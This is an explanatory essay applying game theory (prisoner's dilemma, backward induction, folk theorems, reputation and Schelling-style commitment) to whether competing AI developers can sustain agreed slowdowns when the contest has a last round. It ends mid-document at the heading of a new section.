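# Can enforceable commitments sustain cooperation between competing AI developers when the game has a last round?

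## The game that competing developers are said to play

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are competing to build the most capable AI systems, and the US and Chinese governments also treat this as a contest between states. Many people inside these companies think AI development may soon move too fast for anyone to understand and control the results. They also think a company that slows down alone will mostly just lose its place to a rival. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies expressed both concerns in a petition to the US government. They wrote that each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The blogger thezvi reprinted the petition in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. This situation is usually called a prisoner's dilemma, as in the Axios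 news report *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

The prisoner's dilemma comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Players who expect to meet again can sustain cooperation by threatening to retaliate against anyone who stops cooperating. But if everyone knows which meeting is the last, the threat is worthless there, and cooperation can then fail in every earlier meeting too. Binding commitments can prevent this in theory. Whether they could do so among AI developers depends on what the developers stand to gain and lose, and on who could enforce the commitments.

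### One round

Two developers, A and B, choose at the same time whether to pace, which means holding development to an agreed limit, or race, which means developing at full speed. The points in the table are invented, and more points are better.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A races** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

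If B paces, A gets 3 points by pacing and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both race and get 1 point each, although both would prefer the 3 points they would each get if both paced. The temptation is the extra amount a player gets in one round by racing instead of pacing while the rival paces, which here is 5 − 3 = 2 points.

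Mutual racing is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither developer can gain by changing only its own strategy. If one developer switched to pacing while the other kept racing, its score would drop from 1 point to 0. Mutual pacing is not an equilibrium, because either developer could raise its score from 3 to 5 by switching to racing.

The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation, and in early 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The name comes from a later story about two prisoners, each of whom does better by confessing whatever the other does, though both would do better if both kept silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) records that Flood and Dresher were studying "non-cooperative" games, meaning games whose players cannot make binding agreements. The result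 that both confess holds for players under that condition, and it is an open question how far the condition applies to AI developers.

### Ten rounds

Developers do not choose once. Game theorists call the single round that players repeat the stage game, and they speak of a finitely repeated game when the players go through it a fixed number of times and all know the number. Let A and B play the table above ten times and add up their points. Pacing throughout gives each of them 30, and racing throughout gives each of them 10. (Taking turns at racing would give each 25, so they have no cleverer arrangement of that sort to fall back on.)

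A strategy is now a plan for every possible situation. One simple plan is to pace until the rival races and then to race in every remaining round. If B follows this plan, it strongly deters A from racing from the first round on, because A would get 5 points once and 1 point nine times, a total of 14, instead of the 30 it could get by pacing throughout. But if A paces for nine rounds and races in the tenth, it gets 27 points and then 5, a total of 32, and B has no eleventh round in which to respond.

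Nash equilibrium is a lenient test for games that unfold over time, because plans can pass it even when they contain empty promises. Suppose B plans to race in all ten rounds. A plans to race for nine and promises to pace in the tenth if B has paced in every round before it. These plans form a Nash equilibrium because neither developer gains by changing its plan alone. A can get at most 1 point a round against a constant racer, and B would have to give up nine points to earn a reward worth four. Yet if B did pace for nine rounds, A would do better to break its promise and race in the tenth.

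The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test, subgame perfection, that excludes such plans. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that remains a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onward, even points the players never expect to reach, so it contains no empty threats or promises. In the ten-round game's only subgame-perfect equilibrium, both developers race in every round, whatever has happened before. Game theorists find it by backward induction, solving the last round first, then the one before it, and so on to the start.

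### What a round is, and what could be the last one

AI development does not come in numbered rounds, so anyone who applies the theory has to choose what counts as a round. One candidate is the training run, the long computation that produces a model. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reported that in late 2026 Anthropic chose to delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. A model generation is a longer unit, and a public release is the one that outsiders can observe.

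The choice matters because a developer can retaliate only as fast as it can notice a breach and respond. A rival may train a model and use it internally well before releasing anything. The detection lag is the time between a rival's breach, or its decision to stop, and the moment others learn of it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) has no rounds and lets two firms change speed at any moment. When the paper adds a fixed delay before a firm's internal progress becomes visible, mutual pacing becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In a model with rounds, a longer lag means longer rounds and a greater temptation to cheat in each one.

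Several things could create a last round, and the most discussed is a decisive lead in capability. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) treats the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks, as a single event that ends the game. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, expressed a similar view in September 2026, saying that if China were to pull ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Someone who believes this sees no later round in which to recover from a loss.

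An agreement with an expiry date has a more ordinary kind of last round. If two developers promise to respect a limit until the end of 2028, both can anticipate the final training run under the agreement years ahead. A government could also end the contest between developers by taking over the companies or merging them, although governments might still compete with each other.

Only the expiry date is sure to be known in advance. Nobody can say which training run, if any, will produce a decisive lead, and a takeover may come without notice. Abraham and Moon's team therefore model AGI as arriving at random, with the same chance in every round. Suppose that after each round of the standard example there is a nine-in-ten chance of another, so the game lasts ten rounds on average. Against a rival who punishes the first breach forever, pacing throughout still earns 30 points on average and racing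 from the start still earns 14. But there is no longer a known final round in which a developer could race without fear of retaliation.

Abraham and colleagues assume that the chance of AGI stays constant, but note that it might rise as knowledge accumulates. If two developers both came to believe that the next model would be AGI, they would again be in a game with a known last round.

### Pledges and enforceable restrictions

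In game theory, a commitment is a step that removes or penalises some of a player's own later options and so changes what others expect. Companies and newspapers use the word more loosely, which obscures a distinction that most of the argument depends on.

A pledge is an announced limit that its maker can drop without anyone else imposing a penalty. Suppose A posts a notice on its website that it will train no model above a certain size this year. If A deletes the notice in June, some people will think less of it, but nobody can fine it or stop the training. The accord that President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 is a pledge by his own description. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reported that he called it "morally binding", with no legal force.

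A restriction is enforceable if an outside party can detect a breach and then punish or block it. For example, a regulator might read the electricity meters at A's data centres and have the power to cut the supply if the readings indicate an oversized training run. The limit would then hold even if A changed its mind in June.

A conditional commitment binds only while the other side keeps its part. For example, a contract could require A and B each to stay below the limit as long as an auditor certifies every month that the other does too, and a court could fine whichever breaks the contract first. If the auditor doesn't certify B, A is free to race. This condition addresses the fear of being the only one to slow down. The same fear also lay behind *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's November 2026 proposal for safety standards that all developers would share.

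A commitment can be conditional without being enforceable. For example, A could announce that it will pace if B paces, but that would only be a pledge with a condition attached. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions why anyone should expect a player to carry out an announced plan when the player would gain by ignoring it.

A pledge changes none of the payoffs in the table. If an outside party takes 3 points from any developer that races, however, pacing becomes the better choice whatever the other developer does. A lone racer gets 2, less than the 3 it would have got by pacing. If both race, each gets minus 2, and either would have got 0 by pacing instead.

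The effect of a commitment also depends on when it applies. A regulator that can act only in round ten secures pacing in that round, but round nine is then the last round in which a developer can race without consequences. Assessing any kind of commitment therefore requires knowing which move it changes and in which round.

### Is it really a prisoner's dilemma?

The argument so far assumes that a developer does best by racing alone, followed by mutual pacing, then mutual racing, and does worst by pacing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present a payoff table of this type in *Against racing to AGI* to dispute it. They argue that advocates of racing may overrate the prize, and that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too.

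A shared risk of disaster can change the game without any regulator. Suppose that if either developer races, both face a danger that lowers each one's payoff by 3 points on average. If both pace, each still gets 3. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets minus 3. If both race, each gets minus 2. A developer now does better by pacing if its rival paces, but still does better by racing if its rival races. This is a coordination game, which philosophers call the stag hunt. It has two Nash equilibria, mutual pacing and mutual racing, and mutual pacing is better for everybody.

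The regulator's penalty was also 3 points, but it worked far better because it fell only on whoever raced. A disaster also harms the cautious developer, so the threat of one gives a developer no reason to hold back once it expects its rival to race. Cooperation therefore still depends on trust. A developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to pace or race would be indifferent between the two at a shared cost of exactly 3. At any cost between 2 and 3 it would race, even though both developers prefer mutual pacing and neither would gain by racing if the other paced. But a believable pledge might be enough in this game, because A has nothing to gain from racing once it is confident that B will pace, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma that confidence would only make racing safer.

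Abraham and colleagues give the boundary between the two games as a formula. Let F be the value of reaching AGI first, S the value of coming second, and c the cost that both sides bear if either accelerates. Let x be the chance that a cautious country still comes first against an accelerating one, with x below one half. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x)(F − S) > c

and a coordination game when the inequality runs the other way. The left side is what a country can expect to gain by accelerating alone. If coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2 and x is one quarter, that gain is 2, and a shared cost above 2 turns the dilemma into a problem of coordination.

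The same kind of switch appears in other models. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting mutual pacing is not. When the danger is moderate, both can be equilibria, and when it is high, universal racing no longer is. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and also let one country start ahead. They find a further case in which the leader prefers to pause while the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it. In their model, the incentive to race is strongest when the two countries are nearly level.

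Whether developers face a dilemma can depend on whether we look at a single round or the whole race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both develop unsafely earn 2 each in a round, and two who both develop safely earn only 1 each, so a single round contains no dilemma. Over the whole race, two safe players earn 59 each, while two unsafe players each earn 68 multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster. Once the risk of disaster passes about 13%, the players would be better off if both were safe, although unsafe play still earns more in every round.

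A larger disaster does not necessarily favour restraint, however. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 model of the race to AGI, gives nearly the whole prize to the winner, and under that assumption the size of the shared risk does not affect the decision to deploy. Higher risk even widens the range of conditions in which players deploy despite expecting a loss from doing so. The model differs from more hopeful ones largely in the value it assigns to waiting. If a rival will deploy anyway and take almost everything, a developer that holds back loses the prize and still faces the disaster.

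Nobody has measured these payoffs, and developers and governments act on what they believe the payoffs to be. Abraham and colleagues assume that both sides assess the gains and dangers in the same way, and they list this assumption among the limits of their model. Even within one country, Bessent and the employees who signed the petition clearly assess them differently.

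## Why cooperation unravels before a known last round, and when it does not

Suppose the payoffs are those of the standard example, A and B will play exactly ten rounds, and both know this. Each would collect 30 points if both paced throughout. Under backward induction, which works back from round ten one round at a time, each collects only 10.

### Solving the ten-round game backwards

In round ten, neither A nor B has a later payoff to protect, so each faces the one-round game again. Both race, even if they paced for the first nine rounds, and each gets 1 point.

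In round nine both developers can foresee this. A's choice in round nine changes its payoff in round nine and nothing else, because 1 more point will follow in any case. Over the last two rounds together, the payoffs are these:

| | B paces in round nine | B races in round nine |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces in round nine** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 1, B gets 6 |
| **A races in round nine** | A gets 6, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

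Every number is 1 higher than in the one-round table, but the differences between them are the same, so racing is still better whatever the rival does. In round eight, the developers know that two rounds of mutual racing will follow, which adds 2 to every number. This addition grows to 9 by round one, but racing is still better in every round.

The argument holds for any known, finite number of rounds and for many games besides the prisoner's dilemma. If a stage game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, the finitely repeated game has exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the players repeat the stage equilibrium in every round, whatever has happened before. They must play that equilibrium in the last round, so their behaviour there cannot reward or punish anything they did earlier. The second-to-last round is then effectively the last, and the same reasoning applies back to the first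 round.

In the prisoner's dilemma, neither developer ever paces in a Nash equilibrium, even though plain Nash equilibria allow the empty threats that subgame perfection excludes. If a pair of plans leads either developer to pace, there is a last round in which this happens. Suppose it is round seven, and A paces. Both developers race from round eight on, so A expects 1 point a round after that. If A instead raced from round seven on, it would gain 2 points in that round if B was pacing and 1 point if B was racing. B could punish this only by racing in later rounds, which it was going to do anyway. A would therefore gain by changing its plan, so the plans are not a Nash equilibrium.

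The threat fails because B can do no worse to A than hold it to 1 point a round, which A gets in the stage equilibrium anyway. If B had a harsher move, such as sabotage that left A with less than 1 point, an empty threat to use it could support pacing in a plain Nash equilibrium. In the standard example, Nash plans can include pacing only in situations that the players never reach. In the earlier example, A promised a reward for nine rounds of pacing, but its opponent always raced, so A never had to give the reward.

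According to *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012), John Nash was apparently the first to point out, in private correspondence that Flood quoted in 1952, that finite repetition does not help sustain cooperation. Neyman notes in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that the result also holds for broader kinds of equilibrium, including those in which a mediator privately advises each player what to do. A mediator that can only recommend moves therefore cannot sustain pacing in a finite prisoner's dilemma, even if both sides trust it.

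### Luce and Raiffa, the chain store and the centipede

Few people who understand the backward induction argument have wanted to act on it. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa set it out in *Games and Decisions* (1957) but added that they would not race in every round. Laboratory subjects mostly don't either. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) finds that subjects' early cooperation depends on features of the game that should make no difference under backward induction.

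Selten, who had proposed subgame perfection, found a case that bothered him more. A chain store has branches in 20 towns, and in each town, one after another, a local competitor decides whether to enter the market. If the competitor stays out, it gets 1 and the chain gets 5. If it enters, the chain can share the market, which gives both 2, or start a price war, which gives both 0. In the twentieth town the chain has nobody left to deter, so it shares. A price war in the nineteenth town would therefore deter nobody, so the chain shares there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first town. All 20 competitors enter, and the chain gets 40 in total.

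The chain could instead announce that it will fight every entrant in the first 17 towns. If the competitors believe this and stay out, it earns 17 × 5 from those towns and 3 × 2 from the last three, or 91 in all. Even if ten of the 17 enter and the chain fights them all, it still earns 41. *The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974) describes a "disturbing disagreement between plausible game behavior and game theoretical reasoning" and connects it with the finite prisoner's dilemma. Selten kept the theory as an account of perfect rationality and explained actual behaviour by the limits of people's rationality. He proposed that people decide by routine, by imagining how events might go, or by explicit reasoning, and that they don't always follow the conclusion they reach by reasoning.

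A third puzzle, the centipede game, goes back to the economist Robert Rosenthal. In a common version two piles of coins, one of 4 and one of 1, lie in front of A. A can take the larger pile and leave B the smaller, or push both across the table, in which case both double and B faces the same choice. After four pushes the game ends with 64 coins for A and 16 for B. On the fourth move B would do better to take 32 than to push and receive 16. On the third, A would therefore take 16 instead of the 8 that B would leave. On the second, B would take 8, so A takes 4 coins at the very start and B gets 1. (The name comes from the diagram of a hundred-move version, which has a leg for every move.)

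Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, thought that players should treat such a game as a decision problem for one person. Each player should put a probability on every later move and then choose by working backwards, without assuming that the other player will do the same. If A pushes on the first move and B takes, A gets 2. If B pushes as well, A can take 16. So A should push if it thinks the chance that B will push is greater than one in seven.

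### What to believe after a move that should not have happened

The philosophical objection to backward induction concerns that assumption. Suppose both developers are rational and each knows that the other is, but B paces in round one of the ten-round game. The theory says this cannot happen, yet A still has to decide what to do in round two. Perhaps B paced by mistake, in which case A should expect racing from now on. Perhaps B isn't rational in the relevant sense, or doubts that A is, or hopes to start a run of cooperation. In those cases A may benefit from pacing for a while. If B can anticipate this, pacing in round one might have been sensible.

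In *The Backward Induction Paradox* (1989), Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden accepted that players who share a belief in each other's rationality will race in the last round. But they argued that backward induction also requires the players to believe that this shared belief would survive a cooperative move, and that the players have no good grounds for believing this. Philip Reny reached a related result for games in which players move one at a time. In many of these games, including the centipede game, players cannot hold a common belief in rationality at every point, because some points can be reached only if that belief was wrong.

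Robert Aumann gave the best-known defence of backward induction in 1995, when he proved that common knowledge of rationality implies the backward-induction outcome in games of this kind. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Aumann's players count as rational only if they would choose well at every point in the game, including points they know they will never reach. Ken Binmore objected that this settles the dispute by definition. To judge whether a deviation is rational, a player has to know how the rival would explain it, and rationality alone does not supply that explanation.

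Aumann and his critics can both be right. His theorem follows from its assumptions, but he regarded common knowledge of rationality as an ideal condition that real players seldom meet, and his critics show how little it might take to break it. The dispute matters less for the prisoner's dilemma, because the argument about plain Nash equilibria did not depend on what anyone believes after a surprise. It required only that each developer correctly anticipates the other's plan. If A knows that B will pace until round eight, A will race in round eight, and if B knows that, it will race in round seven. The critics can still fairly deny that developers would know each other's plans so well. Each of the following escapes changes a specific part of the set-up, and none needs an outside party to punish a breach.

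### Something left to lose after the last round

The uniqueness theorem doesn't apply if the stage game has more than one equilibrium. Players can then agree to finish with a good equilibrium if everyone has cooperated and with a bad one otherwise. This threat is credible because no player gains by deviating alone from either equilibrium. Benoit and Krishna (1985) proved in *Finitely Repeated Games* that, under weak conditions, a long enough game has subgame-perfect equilibria with average payoffs arbitrarily close to any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on it.

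The main condition is that every player has at least two different payoffs among the equilibria of the stage game. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, found that a weaker condition is enough. With two players, only one of them, A, needs two different equilibrium payoffs, provided that A can raise or lower B's payoff through moves that are not in A's immediate interest. The prospect of a better or worse ending can induce A to make those moves, which give B something to gain or lose.

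The standard example has one equilibrium, so the theorem does not apply to it, but the developers may have further business together after the ten rounds. Benoît and Krishna (1996), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, treat any finite game as a series of rounds followed by an end-game, and show that cooperation depends on how much the players can lose in the end-game. In one of their end-games, the players divide a pot. Suppose that after round ten A and B each name a way to divide 6 points. If they name the same division they get it, and otherwise they get nothing. They plan to pace for all ten rounds and then take 3 points each. If one races while the other paces, both race in any remaining rounds and the one that paced takes the whole pot.

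If A races in round ten, it gains 2 points in that round but loses its 3 points from the pot. Claiming a share anyway wouldn't help, because A also gets nothing if its claim clashes with B's, and B doesn't want to forgive. Pacing now lasts through the final round. But the example is close to enforcement, because someone has to hold the pot and release it only if the claims match.

A much smaller prize may be enough when players can adjust their moves finely. Benoît and Krishna consider firms that choose how much to produce. With only a penny to divide at the end, the firms can sustain a high level of cooperation if there are enough rounds. Near the end, they restrain production so slightly that cheating would gain almost nothing, and the threat of losing the penny is enough to deter it. Losing the benefit of those rounds is a larger threat, which can support more restraint in the rounds before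 them. AI developers can also vary their speed by degrees, although a training run either exceeds an agreed limit or does not.

### A small chance that the rival reciprocates

Cooperation can also survive a known last round with the payoffs unchanged, if one player is slightly unsure what kind of player the other is. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, suppose that A assigns a small probability δ to B being able to play only tit-for-tat, which means pacing in the first round and then copying whatever A did in the round before. With probability 1 − δ, B is an ordinary rational player.

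The ten-round example gives a rough threshold for δ. Suppose A expects a rational B to race throughout. Racing throughout would then earn A 14 points against tit-for-tat and 10 against the rational B. If A instead paces until B races, and races in round ten regardless, it earns 32 points against tit-for-tat and 9 against the rational B. This second plan is better on average if δ is greater than 1/19, or about 5%. Above that level, it is no longer an equilibrium for both rational players to race from the start.

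A rational B can work this out too, and it has good reason to imitate tit-for-tat. If B ever races when tit-for-tat would have paced, A learns that B is rational, and both race for the rest of the game. B therefore keeps imitating tit-for-tat as long as enough cooperation remains to be worth protecting. A also has reason not to race early, because B would retaliate in the next round whether it is playing tit-for-tat or imitating it well.

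The theorem puts a ceiling on the number of rounds in which either player races, and the ceiling applies to every sequential equilibrium, a version of subgame perfection for games with hidden information. Kreps and colleagues scale the payoffs so that mutual racing is worth 0 and mutual pacing 1, while a lone racer gets a and a lone pacer gets b. The number of rounds with any racing is then at most

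(2a − 4b + 2δ)/δ + 2(2a − 5b + 2δ)/(δ × m)

where m is the smaller of 2 − a − b and 1. The length of the game does not appear in the formula. In a game of a million rounds, the players would pace in nearly all of them.

On this scale the standard example has a = 2 and b = −1/2, so the ceiling on racing rounds is 32/δ + 10. That is 330 rounds if A thinks there is a 10% chance of facing tit-for-tat, and 3,210 if A thinks the chance is 1%. The theorem therefore guarantees no cooperation in a game of ten rounds. The true number of racing rounds may be far lower, since the authors point out that their bounds are loose. In one case where A is certain to face tit-for-tat, a related bound allows about ten rounds of racing, although A should race only in the last.

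Cooperation can continue until near the end even if A knows that B is rational, provided B isn't sure that A knows. B will still imitate tit-for-tat in the hope that A is fooled, and A will act as though it were, because A also profits from the cooperation. Kreps and colleagues extend this argument to further layers of doubt about who knows what. Cooperation until near the end remains rational as long as it isn't common knowledge that B is not a tit-for-tat player.

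The result depends on the kind of doubt, however. A more natural suspicion might be that the rival prefers mutual pacing to racing alone, perhaps because it takes the dangers more seriously. If each side thinks this may be true of the other, the game has an equilibrium in which both pace until the last few rounds, but it also has equilibria without lasting cooperation. If only one side's payoffs are in doubt, both race throughout in this model, as before.

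Other assumptions about irrational players lead to other results. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin showed in 1986 that a small doubt about whether players are rational can, if suitably chosen, support almost any outcome. Benoît and Krishna obtained the same range of outcomes with a single type of irrational player, who is indifferent among all outcomes. The case for cooperation thus depends on what developers suspect about each other, which the theory takes as given.

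### Players who settle for nearly the best

The economist Roy Radner kept the assumption that players have complete knowledge, but supposed that they are content with a plan that comes within a small amount ε of the best possible average payoff per round. In the ten-round example, suppose both developers plan to pace for nine rounds, race in the tenth, and race sooner only if the other does. Each gets 9 × 3 + 1 = 28 points. Either could get 30 by racing one round earlier. A developer that doesn't mind missing those 2 points will stick to the plan.

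Developers may not know when their rivals plan to start racing, and Friedman and Oprea explain why waiting is fairly safe even then. Suppose B plans to pace up to some round and race afterwards. A's best response is to start racing one round before B. If A waits instead, it misses the 2 points it would have gained by racing while B paced, and in the next round it gets 0 points instead of 1. Whenever B starts, waiting loses A at most 3 points, whereas racing far too early could lose it much more. Over T rounds, the loss from waiting averages at most 3/T points a round, so waiting until the last round is good enough for any developer whose tolerance ε is above that. This threshold is 0.3 points a round in a game of ten rounds and 0.03 in a game of a hundred.

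This is another reason to detect breaches quickly. If a contest lasts two years and a developer needs six months to notice a breach and respond, there are four rounds, and the average loss from waiting can reach 0.75 points a round. If the developer needs only one month, there are 24 rounds, and the average loss is at most 0.125 points a round.

The number of competitors also matters. Radner (1980), in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*, found that a cartel can last for any given length of time if the industry's lifetime is long compared with the number of firms. If there are many firms and the lifetime is short, every near-equilibrium comes close to ordinary competition.

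*Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* (Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson, 2002) objects to when Radner's players judge a gain. An extra 2 points in the last round look negligible from the start of a long game, but when that round arrives, they raise a player's payoff from 3 points to 5. In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, only constant racing survives if players judge each gain when they can take it and will not give up a gain of one point or more. Radner's result therefore requires developers to keep considering the contest as a whole until it is nearly over. It also requires the final round to be worth about as much as the others, and a training run that might produce a decisive lead would be worth far more.

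### Limited plans and an uncertain length

A player who cheats only in the last round has to count the rounds. *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Neyman, 1985) uses this fact to show how cooperation can survive a known last round. The players are still selfish, but each must choose a plan that a machine with a limited number of internal states could carry out. Each state prescribes a move, and the rival's move determines which state comes next. Tit-for-tat needs two states, one for pacing and one for racing.

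Suppose that in the ten-round example no machine may have more than nine states. Both developers pace until the rival races and then race for good, a plan that needs only two states. A machine would need ten states to pace nine times and then race, because the rival's behaviour does not change and the machine must count the rounds itself. With nine states, A could race in round nine, but it would then get 24 + 5 + 1 = 30 points, the same as by pacing throughout. Neither developer can gain by changing its plan, and both pace in all ten rounds.

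Neyman's theorem also covers machines large enough to count the rounds. For any whole number k, take a sufficiently long game of T rounds in which each machine has between T^(1/k) and T^k states. The game then has an equilibrium whose average payoff is within 1/k of the payoff from full cooperation. If the size limit grows exponentially with T at a fast enough rate, it makes no difference, and the players again race in every round.

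The limits on the machines' size may be enormous, but the result still doesn't describe a company well, because anyone can count the training runs that remain before an agreement expires. When the machines are big enough to count the remaining rounds, the equilibrium has to fill their memory with an elaborate sequence of moves that each must reproduce. It is hard to imagine an agreement between AI developers working this way.

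A small gap in the players' knowledge of the game's length is a more plausible assumption. Backward induction through ten rounds relies on a long chain of knowledge, in which A knows that round ten is the last, A knows that B knows it, A knows that B knows that A knows it, and so on. Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in repeated games when the number of stages is not commonly known*, showed that a tiny break in this chain is enough to make cooperation possible. His players always know the length T to within a fixed number of rounds. With probability 1 − ε they know it exactly, and their knowledge about each other's knowledge extends to about εT layers. Large departures from the expected length are exponentially unlikely. With 1,000 rounds and an ε of 1%, there are about ten layers of "A knows that B knows", whereas common knowledge would require infinitely many.

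A simpler example comes from *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012). One player receives the true number of rounds and the other receives a number five lower, but neither knows which it has received. If the game has 15 rounds, A might receive 15 and B 10. A must allow for a game of 20 rounds, in which B would have received 20 and would have to allow for 25. Both players know that the game will end, and each knows that the other knows it, but they have no commonly known last round from which to start backward induction. Pacing until the second-to-last round is a subgame-perfect outcome, and so is racing throughout.

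### An ending that comes at random

A random ending removes the known last round, but pacing then depends on how likely another round is. Let p be the chance that another round follows, the same every time, and let both developers pace until one of them races and then race forever. Continued pacing gives A 3 points now, 3 more with probability p, 3 more again with probability p², and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − p). If A races now, it gets 5 points at once and then 1 point in every later round that takes place, for a total of 5 + p/(1 − p). Pacing is at least as good when

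3/(1 − p) ≥ 5 + p/(1 − p)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − p gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4p, and therefore

p ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2

The numerator is the temptation to race, and the denominator is the difference between the payoff from racing alone and the payoff when both developers race. The threat to race forever is credible because each developer's best response to a rival that always races is to race too.

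When p, the chance of another round, is exactly one half, pacing and racing are each worth 6 points on average. Milder punishments require a higher p. If the developers return to pacing after two rounds of mutual racing, p must be at least about 0.62, and a single round of punishment is enough only if the game never ends. A larger gain from racing alone also raises the threshold. If a lone racer got 20 points and its rival lost 20, even permanent retaliation would sustain pacing only if p were about 0.89 or more.

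The chance p that the game continues to another round also depends on how long a round lasts, meaning the time developers take to detect a breach and respond. Suppose the contest has a 20% chance of ending each year. If that takes one year, p is 0.8. If it takes three years, p is about 0.51, barely enough to sustain cooperation in the standard example. If it takes four, p is about 0.41, which is too low.

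Benoît and Krishna warn against assuming that the chance of another round stays constant. In one of their examples, it starts near 1 and declines toward one half, as slowly as one likes. Mutual cooperation brings each player 2 points a round, mutual defection brings 0, and a lone cooperator loses 3. If a lone defector gets 4 points, cooperation requires the chance of another round to be at least (4 − 2)/(4 − 0), or one half, so the players can cooperate. If a lone defector gets 5, the required chance is 0.6. The chance of another round eventually falls below that, and cooperation unravels from there back to the first round, even though the game could go on forever. If the chance falls toward zero, cooperation cannot be sustained in any stage game with a single equilibrium and finitely many moves. The rising chance of AGI that Abraham and colleagues mention would amount to a falling chance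 of another round.

### Which of these conditions could hold between developers

A random ending probably best describes a race toward a breakthrough that nobody can date. With the standard payoffs, to keep cooperating, a developer would have to believe there is at least an even chance that the race will last long enough to detect a breach and respond. Many developers could believe this today and stop believing it one or two model generations later. Developers who expect to stop believing it have a reason to stop cooperating before then.

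Common knowledge of the last round is also unlikely when the end depends on a breakthrough, because companies keep some of their results and forecasts private. An expiry date written into an agreement is common knowledge, but the parties could avoid creating a known last round by leaving the agreement open-ended.

The remaining conditions are harder to meet. Developers can reasonably suspect that a rival might reciprocate, but the guarantee from Kreps and colleagues needs hundreds of rounds, and a contest in which each model generation is a round may have only ten. Radner's assumption that players settle for near-best replies fits a series of ordinary product releases better than a final race for a decisive lead. A second stage equilibrium exists if racing exposes everyone to a serious enough shared danger, as in the coordination game described earlier, and an outside penalty can also create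 one. Future business between the companies could also give them something to lose, unless the race leaves one of them able to ignore the others.

Most of these conditions also allow pacing without guaranteeing it. With a random ending, for instance, mutual racing from the first round is still an equilibrium at every value of p, so two developers that each expect the other to race will both race.

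## Schelling's account of commitment

The ways of avoiding backward induction described so far need conditions that developers may be unable to arrange, such as the right kind of doubt about a rival. A developer has more control over its own freedom to act. The economist Thomas Schelling studied how players can gain by restricting that freedom, usually with nuclear strategy in mind. The background paper for the 2005 Nobel Prize, which Schelling shared with Aumann, contrasts non-cooperative game theory with a branch that starts from the binding agreements players could make. Much of Schelling's work concerns how players without a binding agreement can create one.

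### Gaining by losing an option

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagined a buyer who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows the house is worth that much to the buyer, so a refusal to pay more sounds like a bluff. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, so he would rather go without the house. Once the seller has seen the bet, he can sell for $16,000 or not at all. Schelling concluded from such cases that, paradoxically, a bargainer who can limit his own choices may gain power over the other side.

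In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling put the idea in a form that fits payoff tables. A player commits itself by visibly and irreversibly lowering some of its own payoffs. In the standard example, suppose A arranges to lose 3 points if it races while B paces. One number in the table changes, from 5 to 2:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
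| **A races** | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Suppose B moves first and A sees B's move before choosing. In the original game, A would race whatever B did, so B would race too and each would get 1 point. With the penalty in place, A does better to match B's move. B therefore gets 3 points from pacing and 1 from racing, so it paces. A's score rises from 1 to 3 even though A lowered one of its own payoffs and raised none, and A never incurs the penalty.

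If both developers must choose at the same time, A's penalty is not enough, because B still does better by racing, whatever A does. B has to accept the same penalty. Mutual pacing is then an equilibrium, though mutual racing remains one too. Schelling reached the same conclusion for his own prisoner's dilemma, where both players need the power to make a binding promise if they move together, but only the second mover needs it if they move in turn.

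### Commitments, threats and promises

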